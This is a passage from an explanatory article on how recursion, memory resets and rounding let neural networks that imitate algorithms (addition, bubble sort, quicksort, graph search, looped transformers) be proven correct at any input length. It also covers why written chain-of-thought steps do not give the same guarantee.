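3. ADD calls itself. The new run finds 6, 5 and a carry of 1, so it writes 2, carries 1, shifts the pointers and calls ADD again.
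4. This run finds 2, 1 and a carry of 1. It writes 4, shifts and calls ADD once more, and the last run finds an empty column and stops.

A program that calls itself is recursive. Cai and colleagues trained the network on 200 traces, which are complete records of such calls, for sums of up to three digits. They also trained a non-recursive version on traces in which a single run of ADD goes through all the columns, calling ADD1 and LSHIFT in turn.

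### What the reset removes

In both versions, the network's memory resets to zero whenever a program starts. The non-recursive ADD starts only once, so its memory carries over from each column to the next for the whole sum. By column 1,000, the network has updated that memory about 2,000 times, and the only practical way to find out whether it still makes the right calls is to run it on a sum that long.

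The recursive ADD makes three calls and finishes. Its run for column 1,000 starts from the same zero memory as its run for column 1, so it makes the same calls if the symbols are the same. The network has no information about how many columns came before, and therefore can't contain a version of quus that changes its behaviour at the 1,001st column.

### A complete check with 20,181 sums

Cai and colleagues next list every situation that can arise when each program runs. They start with the symbols that can be under the pointers when ADD begins. They then follow the correct program to see what each call changes, add any new situations to the list, and repeat until no more appear.

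A run of ADD reads the current column and then, after the shift, the next one, so the sums have to cover every pair of neighbouring columns. Each column contains one of 100 pairs of digits, and the right-hand column may or may not have an incoming carry, which gives 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000 cases. The full set has 20,181 sums, and the other 181 presumably cover the leftmost column, which has no digits beside it. This count assumes that the two numbers have the same length and no leading zeros, though Cai and colleagues say both assumptions are easy to drop.

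They ran the trained network on all these sums and compared both its answers and every call it made with the correct program's. Checking the calls matters because a wrong procedure can produce a right answer. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) reports evidence of this in a network trained to imitate insertion sort.

The recursive network made every call correctly. The rest of the proof is by induction, as for a loop in ordinary code. If the network has handled the first k columns correctly, the next run of ADD starts with zero memory and reads a pair of columns from the list, so it repeats calls already checked and found correct. Column k + 1 is then correct too, and so on for a sum of any length.

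This establishes the downward claim for one network. If the network made a mistake on a 5,000-digit sum, the mistake would occur in some run of a program, and the same run would occur in a sum of at most four digits. Four digits are enough because the pair of columns takes two, producing a carry may take one more on the right, and avoiding a leading zero may take one more on the left. An engineer who knew nothing about the list could therefore get the same guarantee by checking the calls on all roughly 82 million sums of up to four digits.

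The non-recursive network also got every sum right, up to 5,000 digits, the longest that Cai and colleagues tried. Both networks passed these tests, but only the recursive one has a proof of correctness. When the researchers trained both versions on just five one-digit sums, though, only the recursive network could do long sums made up of those five, such as 822 + 233.

Success on long random sums can also hide faults. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) cites the Neural GPU, a 2015 network that could add random binary numbers 100 times as long as those it was trained on. Researchers later found that it failed when a carry had to pass through many columns.

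### Bubble sort and quicksort

Bubble sort sweeps through an array from left to right, swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats the sweep until the array is sorted. Cai and colleagues trained three versions on 100 traces of arrays with at most two items. The partly recursive version resets its memory between sweeps, and the fully recursive one also resets it at each step within a sweep. They tested each version on 30 random arrays per length:

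| Version | 2 items | 3 items | 4 items | 8, 20 or 90 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recursive | 100% | 6.7% | 10% | 0% |
| Partly recursive | 100% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| Fully recursive | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The partly recursive version fails because its memory isn't reset during a sweep, and sweeps get longer as the array grows. Even one loop without a reset makes the array's length matter again.

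The table is a little unfair to the non-recursive network, though. A sweep through two items involves only one comparison, so its training never included a sweep with a second comparison.

A variant of the task better shows how a small check can mislead. The network receives only which of two items is larger, instead of the items themselves. Cai and colleagues trained it on two arrays of seven items and one of six. The non-recursive version sorted every test array of two to five items and 87% of those with seven, but only 7% of those with eight and none with nine. The recursive version sorted every test array up to 70 items, the longest tested. This is also the variant they proved correct. Because the network receives so little information, a single array of ten items produces every situation that can arise.

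Quicksort picks one item, moves the smaller items to its left, and then sorts each side in the same way. On this task, the non-recursive network's accuracy fell more gradually as arrays got longer. After training on four traces of five-item arrays, it sorted every test array of three, five or seven items, but only 73% of those with 11 items, 30% with 20 and none with 70. The recursive network sorted them all, and again one ten-item array was enough for the proof.

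These test sets can be tiny because code outside the network handles much of the computation. In quicksort, that code compares the numbers and passes the result to the network, along with a few other yes-or-no facts. The network then selects what to call next. The proof covers those selections and assumes the surrounding code is correct. Even so, Cai and colleagues had to change their first version of quicksort. It generalised just as well, but its extra functions made the list of situations hard to work out.

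### Rounding instead of resetting

A network can also discard irrelevant history by rounding its internal values. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) built networks for graph problems such as finding shortest paths. After every step, the network rounds the state of each node and edge to one of a fixed number of values. Each node also receives a message from exactly one neighbour, rather than a weighted average of all its neighbours' messages, so attention can't spread across more neighbours as the graph grows.

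Because the networks had finitely many states and messages, the researchers could check every possible update, which guarantees the result for graphs of any size. The networks were trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes and were perfect on all six tasks on graphs of 1,600 nodes. On one of these tasks, breadth-first search, a more conventional network got 98.5% of the nodes right at that size but got no whole graph right.

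This success depended on showing the networks the correct algorithm's intermediate steps. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova left out those steps for breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node, no network was perfect, even in validation. The best ones used their k states as labels for distances from the start, and made errors beyond distance k. A procedure can therefore have a size limit even when rounding makes it easier to check.

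Papazov and colleagues train networks with less supervision than Cai and colleagues use. Their training data include what a correct program reads, writes and does with its pointer, but not its internal state or which program called which. After training on sums of up to three digits, some networks added 5,000-digit numbers. Adding two such numbers made up entirely of 9s takes 50,070,010 steps, and the successful decimal networks got every step right.

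A faulty procedure could also have fit the training data. For binary addition, Papazov and colleagues constructed one that matches the correct procedure at every step on all sums of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones. It needs only 14 internal states, compared with 11 for the correct procedure. Many of the trained networks were large enough to contain it but still learned to add long numbers. So training favoured the general procedure here, and the researchers can't yet explain why.

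They extract a finite table of states and actions from a trained network, check the table's transitions, and prove by induction that it adds correctly at every length. The network has no reset, so to extend the proof to the network itself, they have to assume that its internal values never drift too far from the table's states. They could test this assumption only on a limited number of runs. Someone who needs the guarantee can run the table instead of the network.

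### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same layers as many times as the input requires, which removes the limit set by a fixed number of layers. In this way it resembles a loop in ordinary code. But it passes its internal values from each round to the next, so small errors can build up, as they could in the non-recursive adding network.

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) show how this happens. One of their tasks is to start from an entity and follow a chain of relations, as in "the capital of the country where this person was born". They trained two designs on inputs of up to 12 items. One design keeps the current entity at a fixed position and applies the next relation to it in each round. On inputs of 15 items, they could read the correct entity at that position after every round.

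At 30 items, this network was right on only 5.5% of the steps Liang and colleagues examined, which came from the middle of the chain. They then replaced the value at the fixed position with the value from the same round of a run on just the first 20 items, and accuracy on those steps rose to 83.6%. The network could still apply a relation, but the longer input had damaged the value it was applying the relation to. The other design, which passes the current entity along the sequence, also became less reliable with distance, and neither design recovered well from mistakes. Liang and colleagues measured particular networks and did not prove that any length is safe for either design.

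They also found that a network can answer a long problem correctly without following every step. In one task, the network multiplies a running number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. If the next input is 10, the result depends only on the running number's remainder after division by 5, so the network can discard the rest. Some networks solved long problems of this kind even though the researchers could barely recover the early intermediate numbers from the networks' activity.

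In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study a simplified looped transformer that works out which points in a graph are connected. They prove that each round triples the distance over which information travels. Training also leaves a slight bias towards treating all points as connected, and this bias compounds. By their formula, a bias that weakens the useful signal by 1% over the three rounds used in training weakens it by about 25% over six rounds and 92% over eight.

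In the paper's example, a network trained with three rounds on paths of four points was right on paths of 16 points after six rounds, but wrong with fewer or more. For a given graph, the theorem guarantees a range of rounds that will work, even beyond the number used in training. But the range has an upper limit except in special cases, such as a graph that is all in one piece.

*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that evaluates logical formulas with only 280 adjustable weights. It avoids the drift by ending every round in exact symbols. In each round, it finds the most deeply nested bracketed expressions and replaces each with its value, 1 or 0. For example, it turns ((1 or 0) and (not 0)) into (1 and 1), and then into 1.

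The operations "and", "or" and "not" have only eight cases in total if the order of inputs doesn't matter. Ito and colleagues set the weights by hand so that the network gets all eight right, and prove by induction that it correctly evaluates fully bracketed formulas of any depth.

The proof covers the hand-set weights, so the evidence for trained networks comes from tests. Ito and colleagues trained ten networks on formulas nested one or two deep, and nine learned the task. The trained networks made no mistakes on 100 formulas at each depth from 3 to 30. The same design also worked for arithmetic on remainders and for operations on nested lists, with some inputs over 41,000 tokens long. On logical formulas, the accuracy of a standard looped transformer with the same training fell from 100% at depth 2 to 55% at depth 3, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

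This is strong evidence that training can find the general procedure if the design allows few alternatives. But the trained attention weights often differed from the hand-set ones, so the proof doesn't automatically apply to them. The design also relies on brackets to show what to evaluate next, and it doesn't directly handle long addition, where each column depends on a carry from the one before.

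### Why written steps are not a reset

A language model that writes out a sum column by column seems to work like the recursive network, except that everything it has written stays in its input. At column 1,000, the recursive network receives four symbols, while the language model receives the original problem and its work on the previous 999 columns. The language model has to find the right digits and the latest carry in all that text.

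The number of cases to check therefore grows rapidly with length. By the tenth column, the first nine can contain 10^18 combinations of digits, each of which gives the model a different input. A model could learn to ignore everything except the current column and so behave the same way throughout, but a tester would have to prove that it does this at every length, whereas the reset guarantees it by design.

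Old text can also cause new errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that language models make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are still in their input. Keeping only the most recent turns helped models stay accurate for longer, but this works only if no later step needs the deleted text.

Making a fresh call for every step gives a language model something close to a reset. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. At each step, the system discarded badly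 formatted or overlong replies and kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead. It completed the puzzle without an error.

Voting helps a lot if errors are independent. Suppose a single reply is wrong one time in 1,000, and the wrong replies all agree. Without voting, a million moves without an error would be practically impossible. If a move needs a three-vote lead to be chosen, the chance of choosing the wrong one is about one in a billion, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. In the actual run, errors weren't completely independent, since one move took 18 rounds of voting.

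This impressive measurement doesn't prove that the method will work on larger puzzles. The fresh calls remove the history, but the position given to each call still gets longer as the number of disks grows. Twenty disks have about 3.5 billion possible arrangements, far too many to check. The error rate per move did stay about the same with more disks, which supports using the method on larger puzzles.

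In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) let a language model call itself on parts of a problem, with each call working from its own separate text. They prove that any problem a computer can solve can be divided so that the model needs far less text in view at a time. The proof doesn't show that a trained model will find such a division or get each part right.

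### What the guarantee costs

Researchers need a correct program before they can get a proof like the one for addition. Cai and colleagues used theirs to produce the training traces, work out which situations could arise, and check the network's calls. Anyone with such a program for addition could run it directly, so these networks are more useful as a demonstration than for doing arithmetic. Papazov and colleagues hid more of the program from the network but still had to write one for every task.

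The list of situations also has to be complete, because the network may do anything if a long input produces a situation that isn't on it. For topological sorting, which puts tasks in an order that respects their dependencies, Cai and colleagues worked out by hand which situations could arise, then generated random graphs until a set of 73 covered the list.

They say their method doesn't work for images and speech, because the list could be too long to check or even infinite. For instance, a handwritten digit in a sum might be an image of 28 × 28 grey pixels with 256 possible shades each, and there are about 10^1,888 such images. A separate network could first convert the images to ordinary digits, but the proof would then cover only the addition and not the reading of the digits.
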